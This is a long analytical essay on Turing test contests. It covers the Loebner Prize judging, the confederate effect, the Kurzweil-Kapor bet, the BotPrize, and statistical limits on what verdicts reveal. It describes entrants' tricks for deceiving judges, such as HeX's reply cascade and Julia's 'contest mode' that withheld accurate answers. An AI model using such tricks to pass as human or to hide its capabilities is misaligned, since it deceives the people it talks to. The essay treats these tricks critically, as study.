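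The verdicts also depended on whether judges were told how many humans to expect. For a 2014 test at the Royal Society in London, the organisers told all 30 judges that each pair contained one human and one machine, and had them confirm by email that they understood. These judges needed to identify only one party to know what the other was. At Reading in 2008, some pairs were two humans or two programs, and the organisers did not tell the judges about them. Judges there had to assess each party separately, which is harder, so error rates from the two events are not directly comparable.

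### Judging at Reading in 2008

*Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009) is the best account from the judges' side. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and his two colleagues judged the Reading final by invitation and had about two and a half minutes with each hidden party. They learned that a pair might not contain one human and one computer only when Matteo Turilli became convinced, correctly, that both of his were computers.

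Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, who organised the contest, number the judges of this final from 1 to 24 in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*. They count 96 pairs, which is what 24 judges with four pairs each would produce. Accounts of the final usually mention twelve judges, but that seems to be the number who met each program. Five programs meeting twelve judges each would account for 60 pairs, and 24 more were pairs of humans, which leaves 12 for pairs of programs.

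Floridi and his colleagues found that a couple of questions usually exposed the machine. Floridi began one conversation by asking whose hand he would be holding if the two of them shook hands. The human, who turned out to be Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, replied that the conversation should not have mentioned bodily interactions. The program, Jabberwacky, replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." It did no better when Floridi asked how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box, or what was wrong with a sentence saying that the four capitals of the UK are "three, Manchester and Liverpool". Mariarosaria Taddeo asked simpler questions, such as whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford.

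Other judges asked "are you a computer?", "do you believe in God?" and "what do you do for a living?". Floridi and colleagues thought these questions were useless and suspected that they explained most of the programs' successes.

### Choosing a question

Their advice comes from the game of twenty questions, in which you learn a lot from the answer to a good question. They add that a judge should ask questions a program could answer only by understanding them.

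The example below illustrates the effect, using invented percentages for the replies. Suppose a judge at first thinks a hidden party is equally likely to be a human or a program.

| Question | Reply | Humans who give it | Programs that give it | Chance of a human after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a computer? | No | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Are you a computer? | Yes | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| What are three things you could do with a telephone? | A sensible list | 90% | 10% | 90% |
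| What are three things you could do with a telephone? | Anything else | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The second question is one of Taddeo's. A "no" to the first gives the judge little evidence, because nearly all humans say no and programmers write programs that say no. The strength of the evidence depends on the reply's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reply is from a human than from a program. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the "no" and 90/10, or 9, for the sensible list. If the judge starts at 50 per cent, ten independent replies as weak as the "no" would raise the chance of a human only to about 63 per cent, while two as strong as the list would raise it to about 99 per cent.

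A good question can still fail in two ways. Programmers who have seen it can store an answer, so judges have to keep inventing new questions. The humans may also fail to give the sensible answer. If only 60 per cent of them list three uses for a telephone, and the others joke or ask why the judge wants to know, a judge who treats every odd reply as proof of a machine will be wrong about 31 per cent of those replies. Hodges's reply to the handshake question could easily have misled a judge in this way, since he did not answer it.

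Floridi and his colleagues may have been less successful than they thought. Shah and Warwick (2010) reply in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* that the three of them had judged nine of the 96 pairs and had mistaken a machine for a human and a human for a machine without noticing. Their combined rate of correct identification was below 56 per cent. Either five correct out of nine pairs or ten correct out of eighteen hidden parties would give 55.6 per cent. A judge who guessed would identify half of the individual parties correctly but both members of a pair only a quarter of the time, so the three could have done hardly better than chance or a good deal better.

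Shah and Warwick were defending their own contest, and nine pairs is a very small sample. Their reply is still damaging, because the three judges had written that their first question was almost always enough. The judges' argument for informative questions doesn't depend on their own score, but the reply suggests that a judge can ask a good question, misread the answer and be just as confident.

### Humans taken for programs

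Judges also mistook humans for programs, often enough that the error got a name, the confederate effect. In 1991 they misjudged Clay, who seemed to know too much about Shakespeare. In 1993 five judges misjudged the confederate discussing abortion, and two misjudged the one discussing martial arts, who wrote awkward English and asked what "succinct" meant. With eight judges and five confederates, at least seven of the forty verdicts on humans were wrong. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* describes the same error at a 2012 event at Bletchley Park.

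In the Reading transcripts, one judge asked an international student for his favourite film, and the student typed the question back. He also answered several other questions with questions of his own. The judge labelled him a machine and gave him 60 out of 100 for conversation, with the comment "missed some questions". The verdict was reasonable, because the student had behaved much as ELIZA would have.

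A journalist who wrote about the contest for The Times made a worse mistake, judging a woman to be a machine and a program to be human. He opened both conversations by asking whether he was talking to the human or the computer. The program, Eugene Goostman, which played a Ukrainian boy, rambled about its programmer friends and something called the "Aye-Aye Engine". The woman asked, "What do you think?", and he told her that a computer would say just that. He next asked her about Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president, and she said she didn't know her.

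The judge's first question was slightly more useful than Floridi and his colleagues would say. A plain yes or no would have told him nothing, but the program gave an irrelevant reply and the woman gave a relevant one. He even complained that the program kept changing the subject. He asked only the woman about Palin, as Shah and Warwick point out, so he had no second answer to compare with hers. He also had no particular reason to expect a program to know less about Palin than a human in Reading did.

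That game was Eugene Goostman's only success in the 2008 final. When a judge has to pick the human from a pair, the program wins whenever the confederate loses. If one confederate in ten is strange enough to lose to any program, even a very poor program will win about one game in ten. A program's score can also rise from one year to the next because the confederates got worse. The organisers at Reading sensibly included pairs of humans, which let them see how often judges rejected a human when there was no program to compare them with.

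Organisers gave the confederates very little guidance. Salon's *Machine Language* (1997) was written by the only human among five programs, whom Hugh Loebner told, "Don't try to be a computer." The Reading organisers asked their confederates to be themselves, and Christian got the same advice a year later. He thought it naive, since the programmers had spent years learning to steer conversations towards their programs' strengths. In the 2008 transcripts he found humans so dull that one judge apologised for boring them with talk about the weather. He prepared for months instead. Charles Platt, a journalist who won the prize for the most human confederate in 1994, said he won by being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

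Shieber (2011) points out in *Inverting the Turing Test* that this prize goes to the confederate whose replies differ most from the tricks the programs happen to use. The programs of the time handled each remark separately and dodged factual questions, so a good confederate would answer directly and refer back to earlier remarks. Shieber thought knowing this would help the judges even more, and that the programs would have had no hope against judges who questioned them as Turing's specimen judge does.

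In Turing's game, the second player tries to help the questioner, so preparing the confederates is closer to his design than telling them to be themselves. Preparation also makes the test harder for the program, so a contest that prepares its confederates one year and not the next has changed its standard.

### The case for ordinary judges

Turing wanted ordinary people as judges, though Floridi and his colleagues questioned why the untrained "man in the street" should test for intelligence when nobody would test a nuclear power station that way. Turing's 1950 forecast was about an "average interrogator", and in a 1952 BBC discussion he proposed a jury "who should not be expert about machines". He also wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to face a real man, so that its members could not simply say "machine" every time.

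*The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) defends this choice. The test measures whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a human's, and people are fallible, so Warwick and Shah treat the judges' errors as part of the result. Their 30 judges at the Royal Society included a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and two actors.

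They have also defended the five-minute limit with research on first impressions. In one experiment, 80 undergraduates watched people making true or false confessions, and those who saw 15-second clips were better at spotting the lies than those who saw a full minute. Earlier studies had found that experienced police investigators were no better at this than anyone else, though they were more suspicious. But the undergraduates could see the speakers and could not ask them questions, whereas a text-only game deliberately removes faces and voices and lets judges ask questions. A judge with more time can ask a follow-up question or return to something said an hour earlier, which is where the old programs were weakest.

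Asking questions seems to help. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues found that people who read transcripts of imitation games were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations. In 1991, however, the audience only read along and still did better than the judges, though its members could confer.

Whether ordinary judges are suitable depends on what the organisers want to know. To learn how many members of the public a program would deceive in a short chat, they need members of the public and a short chat. Floridi and his colleagues admit as much in an aside: "Unless that is the sort of dude you wish to fool." Even then, the contest is an imperfect model of everyday deception, because the judges know that a machine may be present. If the organisers want to know whether a program can hold its own in any conversation, a judge who asks about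 the weather is wasting time.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Shieber holds that Turing's real test has no time limit. Floridi and his colleagues suggested borrowing time controls from chess, with games ranging from a single question to seven hours. The most detailed published plan for a long test comes from *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), a $20,000 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

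Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Each bettor, or someone who represents his views, sits on a committee with a third member whose views fall between theirs. The committee picks three judges and three confederates, and the judges must not know the confederates personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each confederate for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Two hours is 48 times as long as the Reading judges had with each party. The computer and the confederates may invent their life stories.

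To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- When the judges rank the four parties from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three confederates.

The second condition is a useful safeguard because a program that two judges called human would still fail if all three ranked it the least human of the four.

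The rules require no expertise or training of the judges and leave the choice to the committee's "best judgment". Kapor's side has good reason to want searching questioners, so the committee would probably end up with some, but nothing guarantees it. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not specify whether the computer has to pass all of them or only one.

Long interviews also take a lot of time. The 24 hours of a single trial would be enough for 288 five-minute games, which would give a much better estimate of how often the program fools people. The long interviews would give only three verdicts on the program, though each would be based on far more evidence.

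When the organisers of the Royal Society test announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil did not claim victory. He rejected the result and blamed much of the trouble on Turing's failure to specify the rules. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In December 2026 the bet still has three years to run, and nobody appears to have announced a session under its rules. Language models have since done well in short games, but those results do not count towards the bet.

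## Paying entrants to fool the judges

Transcripts of earlier Loebner contests were public, so entrants could study what judges asked and which replies had worked. Several entrants described how they built their programs, and their accounts show what kind of work the prize rewarded.

### How Hutchens built HeX

Jason Hutchens won the 1996 contest with HeX, a program he entered partly to make a point. He had given himself one month to write something that could beat the programs of Weintraub, Whalen and Garner, who had been working on theirs for years. He wrote beforehand that if he succeeded, there was "something wrong with the way the contest is structured".

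Hutchens started with the transcripts of all the previous contests. Judges nearly always ended a question with a question mark, and most questions began with a word such as "what" or "why". HeX could therefore copy the rest of the question into a stock reply, so that "What is a glooble?" produced "I don't know what a glooble is". Hutchens also found that judges most often recognised programs by their word-for-word repetition, and that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. He gave HeX emotions after reading an article by Charles Platt, the bad-tempered confederate of 1994, and modelled its personality on his own.

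HeX dealt with the judge's sentences one at a time, in this order:

1. It looked for keywords and searched a database for a matching reply that it had not yet used.
2. If it found none, it checked for common trick questions, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. If the sentence was not a trick, it generated some babble and used it if the result met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
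4. If the babble failed, it turned the judge's own words into a reply, using one of several hundred templates.
5. After replying, it sometimes raised a new subject, for which the database already held answers.
6. If the judge typed nothing, it joked about the silence.
7. If nothing else worked, it complained about the judge's grammar, and when it ran out of complaints it printed whatever babble it could generate.

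The babble came from MegaHAL, a program that Hutchens had written earlier and entered separately, expecting it to come last. MegaHAL picks each word according to how often that word followed the previous two in the text it has analysed. It favours sentences that contain the judge's keywords, to make the result look like an answer.

Judges could see each message being typed, so Hutchens also had to make his program imitate human typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. He objected because Turing had meant the judge to rely only on the words.

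In his sample conversation, a tester says he is feeling great and HeX replies, "it's your business, mate!" When the tester complains that this isn't very nice, HeX agrees but asks who cares. A rude reply doesn't have to fit the previous remark very well, which may be why Platt's example was so useful to a programmer.

The one-month figure slightly understates the work, since MegaHAL, the most complicated part, already existed. Hutchens could also draw on five years of other people's trial and error. But this supports his point about the contest, because anyone could copy a reply that had worked. Tricks therefore took less work every year, while the transcripts did little to help anyone write a program that understood the questions.

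Hutchens later argued that Turing's game is a poor test of intelligence because it relies on fooling people, which can be very easy. His own win does not show that fooling people is easy, because HeX only had to seem more human than the other programs. A program could do that without convincing any judge that it was a person.

### Three entrants who tried something else

Thomas Whalen's program TIPS was designed to give information on a particular topic, which suited the restricted contest it won in 1994. When the 1995 contest allowed questions on any topic, Whalen needed another way to limit the conversation. He invented a cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, and so would know nothing about books, newspapers or evening television. He also made up a story in which the boss suspected the cleaner of stealing a radio from a laboratory, and stored answers to the questions he hoped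 judges would ask about it.

The program did well when a judge asked where the cleaner worked and why the boss was angry. But when the cleaner mentioned a bad stomach and the judge asked about "taking pepto", a stomach medicine, the program replied, "I never stole nothing in my life", presumably because of the word "taking".

Hutchens thought Whalen's approach more sophisticated than Weintraub's, but Weintraub won. Whalen blamed his loss on his refusal to use non sequiturs. He had noticed that judges tolerated an irrelevant reply more readily than "I don't know", and that they did not consider his program intelligent just because it had a well-defined personality. Hutchens read Whalen's account of the defeat before he wrote HeX.

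*CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes entering Julia, a program that had been running since January 1990 in text-based multiplayer worlds on the internet, where it gave players directions and told them who was around. According to a message quoted by the AI researcher Lenny Foner in *What's an Agent, Anyway?*, when a judge asked Julia's age in 1991, it truthfully answered one year and ten months. Mauldin then added a "contest mode", which turned off some of its fast, accurate answers. In a later test, Julia gave its age as two and a half with contest mode off and 21 and a half with it on.

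Julia's contest topic in 1992 was hockey, and it also talked about hockey to ordinary players when it could not interpret what they typed. One player, Lara, took Julia for a dull person and began to avoid it, so she missed the help it could have given her. Foner thought Julia's human manner usually made it more useful, even to people who knew what it was. Contest mode is a clearer case of harm, because it made the program less informative only to please the judges.

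Mohan Embar, who wrote Chip Vivant, wanted to win with a program that could answer simple factual questions. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections* he says he sent his consulting clients away and spent five months on the program. He worked from the previous year's screening questions, such as what a hammer is for and whether a grape is larger than a grapefruit. Chip could tell him whether an orange was bigger than the moon, but none of the five rival programs he tried online could.

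Embar also wanted Chip to say openly that it was a program. The main organiser warned that this would probably hurt its chances badly, and Loebner called it a "show stopper", so Embar made Chip joke about its identity instead. The preliminary judges mostly asked about things like its favourite colour. Embar had hoped to avoid ready-made replies but began adding them "shovelful after shovelful". Chip still missed the final, which Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal, two of the programs that had failed his question about the orange, reached.

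Chip Vivant had many faults. It would say it had memorised a fact and then fail to recall it, and Embar was unsure whether its bugs or its lack of entertainment had cost him the place. The program won the prize in 2012, but his account still shows the contest pushing him away from the work he thought worthwhile.

### A model of the entrant's choice

A small model shows why this should happen. Suppose that a program's score depends on its capability and on tricks that impress judges without making the program more capable. Tricks pay well at first and then less and less, because the tenth joke about a silent judge adds less than the first. Capability pays slowly, because a program that can compare an orange with the moon will still fail most of the questions a judge might ask. With invented numbers, the score might be:

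score = 0.1 × hours spent on capability + 4 × √(hours spent on tricks)

| Entrant | Hours on capability | Hours on tricks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only on capability | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| Works only on tricks | 0 | 200 | 57 |
| Makes the best use of 1,000 hours | 600 | 400 | 140 |

The second entrant beats the first with less than half the work. Each hour on capability adds 0.1 points. After *t* hours on tricks, another hour on them adds about 2/√*t* points, which is 0.2 after 100 hours and 0.1 after 400. An entrant who wants the highest score should therefore spend 400 hours on tricks before starting on capability. If all the entrants want to win and have less than 400 hours, none of them works on capability, and the scores measure only how much work each did on tricks.

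Few people would write a chatbot for $2,000, but the contest favors tricks even if entrants don't care about the money. If some entrants like tricks and others, such as Whalen and Embar, dislike them, those who like them will tend to win.

This conclusion would no longer hold if tricks stopped helping entrants win. By 2018 the organisers were marking answers in the selection round. AISB, the British AI society that then ran the contest, published the transcripts, which include a program that played a 28-year-old with plenty of attitude. Asked who said "I have a dream", it talked about dreams of the sea and scored 0. It scored 0 again when it told the questioner to work out an answer for himself. Such marking penalises dodging a factual question, though the final still rewarded seeming human.

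There is little sign that entrants in the Loebner contests had so much time that they ran out of useful tricks. Weintraub spent five years on PC Therapist, and Hutchens still concluded from the transcripts that it was probably a variation on ELIZA. If there was a point at which entrants ran out of tricks, it must have been far beyond 400 hours.

The model of entrants' incentives also changes if capability becomes easy to obtain, as it has now that anyone can use a language model trained by somebody else. An entrant can then combine capability with tricks for fooling the judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used GPT-4.5 and still prompted it to adopt a humanlike persona.

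### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, the program that beat the journalist from The Times in 2008, owed much of its success to its persona, a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a guinea pig and a father who is a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen developed the program in St Petersburg from 2001. Veselov chose the age because a 13-year-old can plausibly know some things and not others, and the boy's nationality helps to excuse his mistakes in English.

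At the Royal Society in June 2014, each of 30 judges compared five programs with humans in five-minute conversations. Ten judges, or 33 per cent, took Eugene for a human. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program had scored 29 per cent at a similar event at Bletchley Park two years earlier, and nobody had announced a pass then.

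Turing's 30 per cent was a forecast, not a pass mark, which is enough to make the claim wrong. Critics also pointed out that other programs had done better. Weintraub's PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991, and a version of Rollo Carpenter's Cleverbot had received 59.3 per cent of 1,334 votes at an Indian festival in 2011. Warwick answered that his event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, with independent verification and no restriction on topics. The lack of topic restrictions is a good reply to the 1991 example, because the topic rule that year protected PC Therapist.

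The computer scientist Scott Aaronson talked to Eugene shortly afterwards. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program replied that it could not decide just then. It also replied that a camel might have three legs, and it answered a question about millipedes with a joke about Chernobyl mutants. Eugene's persona as a foreign teenager would excuse bad grammar, but any 13-year-old knows that Everest is bigger than a shoebox. The persona helps only if it makes judges less likely to ask such questions, or less willing to hold the answers against a child.

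Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticised the 2014 announcement, thought programs like Eugene might make good characters in video games. A contest for game characters that seem human had already run for several years.

### The BotPrize

Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, proposed testing whether a program, or bot, can play a computer game like a human, and reported on the first contest, held in 2008. The game was Unreal Tournament 2004, in which players run around a three-dimensional arena shooting one another. The organisers turned off the chat, so judges had to decide from the play alone.

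At first the judges rated each player's humanness from 1 to 5. Later, players used a special gun to tag opponents as human or bot. According to *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the organisers also cut weapon damage to 40 per cent of normal so that players would survive long enough to decide. A bot's score was the percentage of times it was tagged as human, and it needed more than 50 per cent for the grand prize.

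Two bots were tagged as human more than half the time in 2012. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, give 52.2 per cent for MirrorBot, from 23 judgements, and 51.9 per cent for their own UT^2, from 27. That is 12 out of 23 and 14 out of 27, so one different tag would have put either bot below 50 per cent. The human players averaged only 40 per cent, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

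Gizmodo objected that humans should have scored 100 per cent and that the judges had plainly failed. The objection is basically right, although a perfect score is too much to expect in a shooting game. The other four bots scored between 16 and 36 per cent, and the average for all six was about 34, only six points below the average for humans. The judges could barely tell the two groups apart, and they usually took members of both for bots. A bot that scored above 50 per cent therefore matched the judges' idea of a human better than most humans did.

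The winners had worked on that idea directly. MirrorBot copied the behaviour of other players, and the paper *MirrorBot* presents this copying as the source of the bot's improvement. Jacob Schrum, one of the programmers of UT^2, told UT Austin News that a bot rewarded only for killing its enemies would evolve perfect aim, which would give it away. He and his colleagues therefore made UT^2's aim worse when it moved fast or shot from a distance. They also made it chase particular opponents even when this did it no good, as human players do. UT^2 also pretended to use the tagging gun because human players used it.

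The effort model needs a change for the BotPrize. Capability earned a chatbot some points, though fewer than tricks did, but too much of it lost points in this game, so programmers had to hold it back. A bot with human weaknesses better suited the contest's purpose, which was to produce opponents that people would enjoy playing against, though penalizing capability would be a serious fault in a contest about skill. Hingston told MIT Technology Review that the BotPrize could make games more fun by providing "more interesting opponents".

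The organisers still had to find judges who could recognise human play. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), José Hernández-Orallo mentions the view that people do this better by watching recordings than by playing, and reports that the 2014 contest added online spectators as judges. TechRaptor reports that MirrorBot won again that year but finished three percentage points behind the highest-scoring human. The method of judging may therefore have contributed to the 2012 result, although the best human is a stricter comparison than the average one.

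### Whether Turing is to blame

Hutchens blamed the imitation game itself for rewarding deception. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that this criticism fits Weizenbaum's version of the test much better than Turing's, and that the Loebner entrants were following Weizenbaum. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to play the game well, and expected the work to take about fifty years. Weizenbaum published an article in 1962 on how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and followed it with ELIZA four years later.

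Gonçalves goes further and argues that Turing excluded any machine built specifically to pass. His best evidence is a 1951 lecture about educating a machine through experience, in which Turing warned that a teacher could arrange the experiences so that the machine simply grew into a form decided in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Gonçalves also cites the 1950 paper, where Turing expected a learning machine to pick up human fallibility without special coaching.

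These passages show what sort of machine Turing hoped for, but they don't set a rule for which machines may enter. The lecture was about teaching machines, and the remark about fallibility was a prediction. Elsewhere in the 1950 paper, Turing answered the objection that perfect arithmetic would expose the machine by saying that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. HeX's typing errors were the same kind of trick. Gonçalves has better support for his claim that deception was only a means to an end for Turing, since much of the paper is about learning machines and none of it is about prizes.

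Even if Gonçalves is right about the rule, organisers cannot enforce it through a typed conversation. He compares this to a physicist having to check for sabotage before running an experiment. Organisers would have to inspect each program and find out how its author made it, whereas the Loebner Prize organisers offered money and asked the judges to go by the replies.

### Measuring deception for its own sake

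Another defence of these contests is that the ability to pass for human matters whether or not it involves intelligence. Foner prints part of a log in which a player called Barry spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce the program Julia. Barry kept asking how Julia could type so fast, and twice came close to the answer, but still invited it to his room. Julia's parser was so simple that it accepted an offer of cake with glass shards, saying it adored cake, as Foner shows in *A peek at Julia's implementation*. Such a program should score almost nothing on a test of intelligence, but its success with Barry should count in a test of how easily people can be deceived.

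Paying people to find the tricks in the effort model is useful for studying deception, because those tricks are what a researcher would need to measure. But Loebner judges, unlike Barry, were looking for programs. A realistic trial would have to hide from participants that they might be talking to a program, and the organisers would then have to justify deceiving people who had not agreed to it.

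## How much a verdict tells: samples, odds and bits

The Loebner judges spent their time working out which terminals had programs behind them, but the organisers already knew this because they had connected the terminals. The contest was supposed to reveal how capable each program was, which the organisers did not know. A verdict can be good evidence about whether a hidden party is human and still be nearly worthless as evidence about capability.

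### Telling humans from programs in 1991

On Shieber's figures, the ten judges of 1991 gave 80 verdicts:

| Hidden party | Judged human | Judged a computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Programs | 8 | 52 | 60 |

The judges correctly identified 85 per cent of the humans (their sensitivity) and 87 per cent of the programs. Humans made up 20 of the 80 cases, so a case picked at random had a 25 per cent chance of being human. That chance rose to 68 per cent (17 in 25) if the judge said "human" and fell to about 5 per cent (3 in 55) if the judge said "computer".

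Information theory turns this into a single number. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Mutual information is the average amount by which a verdict reduces the uncertainty. For 1991 the uncertainty was 0.81 bits beforehand, 0.90 after a verdict of "human" and 0.31 after a verdict of "computer", so the mutual information was

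0.81 − (25/80 × 0.90 + 55/80 × 0.31) ≈ 0.32 bits

That is about two-fifths of the original uncertainty. (A verdict of "human" increased the uncertainty, because 68 per cent is closer to an even chance than 25 per cent is.) If only two judges mistook Clay for a computer, as Epstein once wrote, the figure is 0.37 bits.

The 0.32 bits measure how well the judges could tell humans from programs. Perfect judges would have supplied the full 0.81 bits, but they would have labelled all six programs computers, which would not have shown which program was best. If a program became indistinguishable from a human, the verdicts would carry no information about which was which. A contest could therefore score well or badly on this measure without anyone learning what the programs could do.

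### From a pass to capability

To learn about capability from a pass, we need to know how often capable programs pass and how often incapable ones do. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and it tells us how far to change the odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

Turing used this rule to break codes. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published in 2015, he called it the factor principle and illustrated it with made-up figures about death. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two-thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of other men do. If we learn that a man died in bed, the likelihood ratio is (2/3) ÷ (1/4), or 8/3. The odds that he died of heart failure rise from 1:4 to 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent. Turing then added two more facts, about the man's father and the floor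 he slept on, and multiplied the three ratios to reach odds of 16:1. He pointed out that multiplying the ratios works only if the facts are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among those who did not.

Suppose that half of the programs in a contest are capable and the other half rely on tricks. If capable programs pass a judge 60 per cent of the time and trick programs 40 per cent, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A pass raises the chance that the program is capable from 50 to 60 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 40 per cent. The verdict carries 1 − H(0.6), or about 0.03 bits, of information. The table gives other invented pass rates, also starting from even odds.

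| Capable programs that pass | Trick programs that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed on average for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.03 | 37 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.71 | 1.1 |

With pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the number of passes minus the number of failures matters. Odds of 20 to 1 require a lead of about 7.4 passes. A capable program gains on average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of a pass per verdict, so it needs about 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 verdicts on average to reach that lead.

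The figure of 37 verdicts is only an average. After that many, a capable program would have reached 20 to 1 in slightly less than half of all contests. In about 11 per cent, it would have failed more often than it passed, and the evidence would point the wrong way. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) notes that the spread in the weight of evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) is often comparable to its average. Its author knows of no general proof, but says Turing was aware of the variation.

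Most Loebner panels had far fewer than 37 judges. In 2011 each program faced four adult judges. Suppose a capable program has a 60 per cent chance of passing each judge and an incapable one has a 40 per cent chance. Starting from even odds, a program that passed all four would have odds of only 5 to 1 of being capable, and a capable program would pass all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

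Starting from even odds is also generous, since most of the early entrants were descendants of ELIZA. If only one entrant in twenty is capable, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the chance that an entrant is capable from 5 per cent to about 7. A ratio of 19 raises it to 50 per cent, so even with the best judges in the table, an entrant that passed once would be as likely to be incapable as capable.

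Nobody measured these pass rates for the Loebner contests. Measuring them would have required programs whose capability the organisers had established in some other way. The trick programs may even have passed more often than the capable ones. Whalen thought he lost in 1995 because his program avoided non sequiturs. If programs like his pass less often than those that change the subject, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and a pass should lower our estimate of the program's capability.

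### Three judges out of twelve

The pass rates in the table are invented, so they are known exactly. A real contest gives only an estimate of a program's pass rate, and the estimate is poor when there are few judges.

Turing stated his forecast as a rate. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the forecast's "average interrogator" is mainly a statistical abstraction, the average of many people's judgements, though most readers have taken it to mean an ordinary person. The two readings are compatible. Kabbach also quotes the philosopher James Moor, who in 1976 restated the test as the question of whether an interrogator's chance of a correct identification is, on average, significantly above 50 per cent, so on this reading a single event is a sample.

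Elbot fooled three of its twelve judges in 2008. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty in such a rate as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 per cent of samples. The intervals below use Edwin Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Program | Judges fooled | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
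| PC Therapist, 1991 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Elbot, 2008 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |

Elbot's interval includes both 30 per cent and 50 per cent, so the result is consistent with a program that meets Turing's forecast and with one that judges cannot distinguish from a human. It is also consistent with a program they nearly always catch. A fourth success would have made a much better newspaper story but moved the interval only to 14 to 61 per cent. A program with a true rate of 25 per cent would fool at least four judges out of twelve about 35 per cent of the time.

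Contests also draw attention to the best result, which is partly due to luck. The five programs in the 2008 final fooled judges five times in sixty games. If they had all been equally convincing, each with a one-in-twelve chance of fooling any judge, at least one would still have fooled three or more of its twelve judges about 31 per cent of the time, so Elbot's lead is weak evidence that it was better than the others. The same calculation for 1991 gives a less than 4 per cent chance that any of six equally convincing programs would fool five or more judges. Weintraub's program probably did have an advantage, though it may have come from the whimsical topic.

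Running more games would reduce the sampling error, but slowly. To estimate a rate near 30 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 320 games, or 27 hours of five-minute conversations. The verdicts also need to be independent. If they share a cause, such as a dull confederate or the faulty software of 2004, *n* verdicts are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of just 0.1, twelve verdicts are worth fewer than six.

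An overall rate can also hide differences among judges. If a program fools 25 per cent of judges, each judge might have a one-in-four chance of being fooled, or a quarter of them might be fooled almost every time and the rest never. The two cases look identical if each judge meets the program only once. Turing's 1952 proposal that each jury should judge many times would distinguish them.

### Two panels in 2011

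The 2011 contest at the University of Exeter had two panels, which gives a rare chance to check whether a ranking stays the same with different judges. The adult panel included a professor of artificial intelligence and a New Scientist correspondent. The junior panel was four school pupils, who had ten minutes for each round. No program fooled anybody on either panel, so the organisers could not separate the finalists by win rate and awarded the prizes by rank. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) gives the average ranks, with 1 as the best.

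| Program | Adult panel | Junior panel | Both panels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.375 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 | 2.125 |
| Chip Vivant | 3 | 2.75 | 2.875 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 | 2.625 |

If the organisers had pooled the eight judges, Zoe would have won the bronze medal and $4,000 instead of Rosette.

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Between these two panels it is about −0.63, after allowing for the tie between Tutor and Zoe. But with only four programs, two unrelated rankings with the same tie would produce a correlation at least this far from zero half the time. The figures therefore cannot establish whether the adults and teenagers agreed or disagreed about what seems human, although the university called the junior ranks "significantly different".

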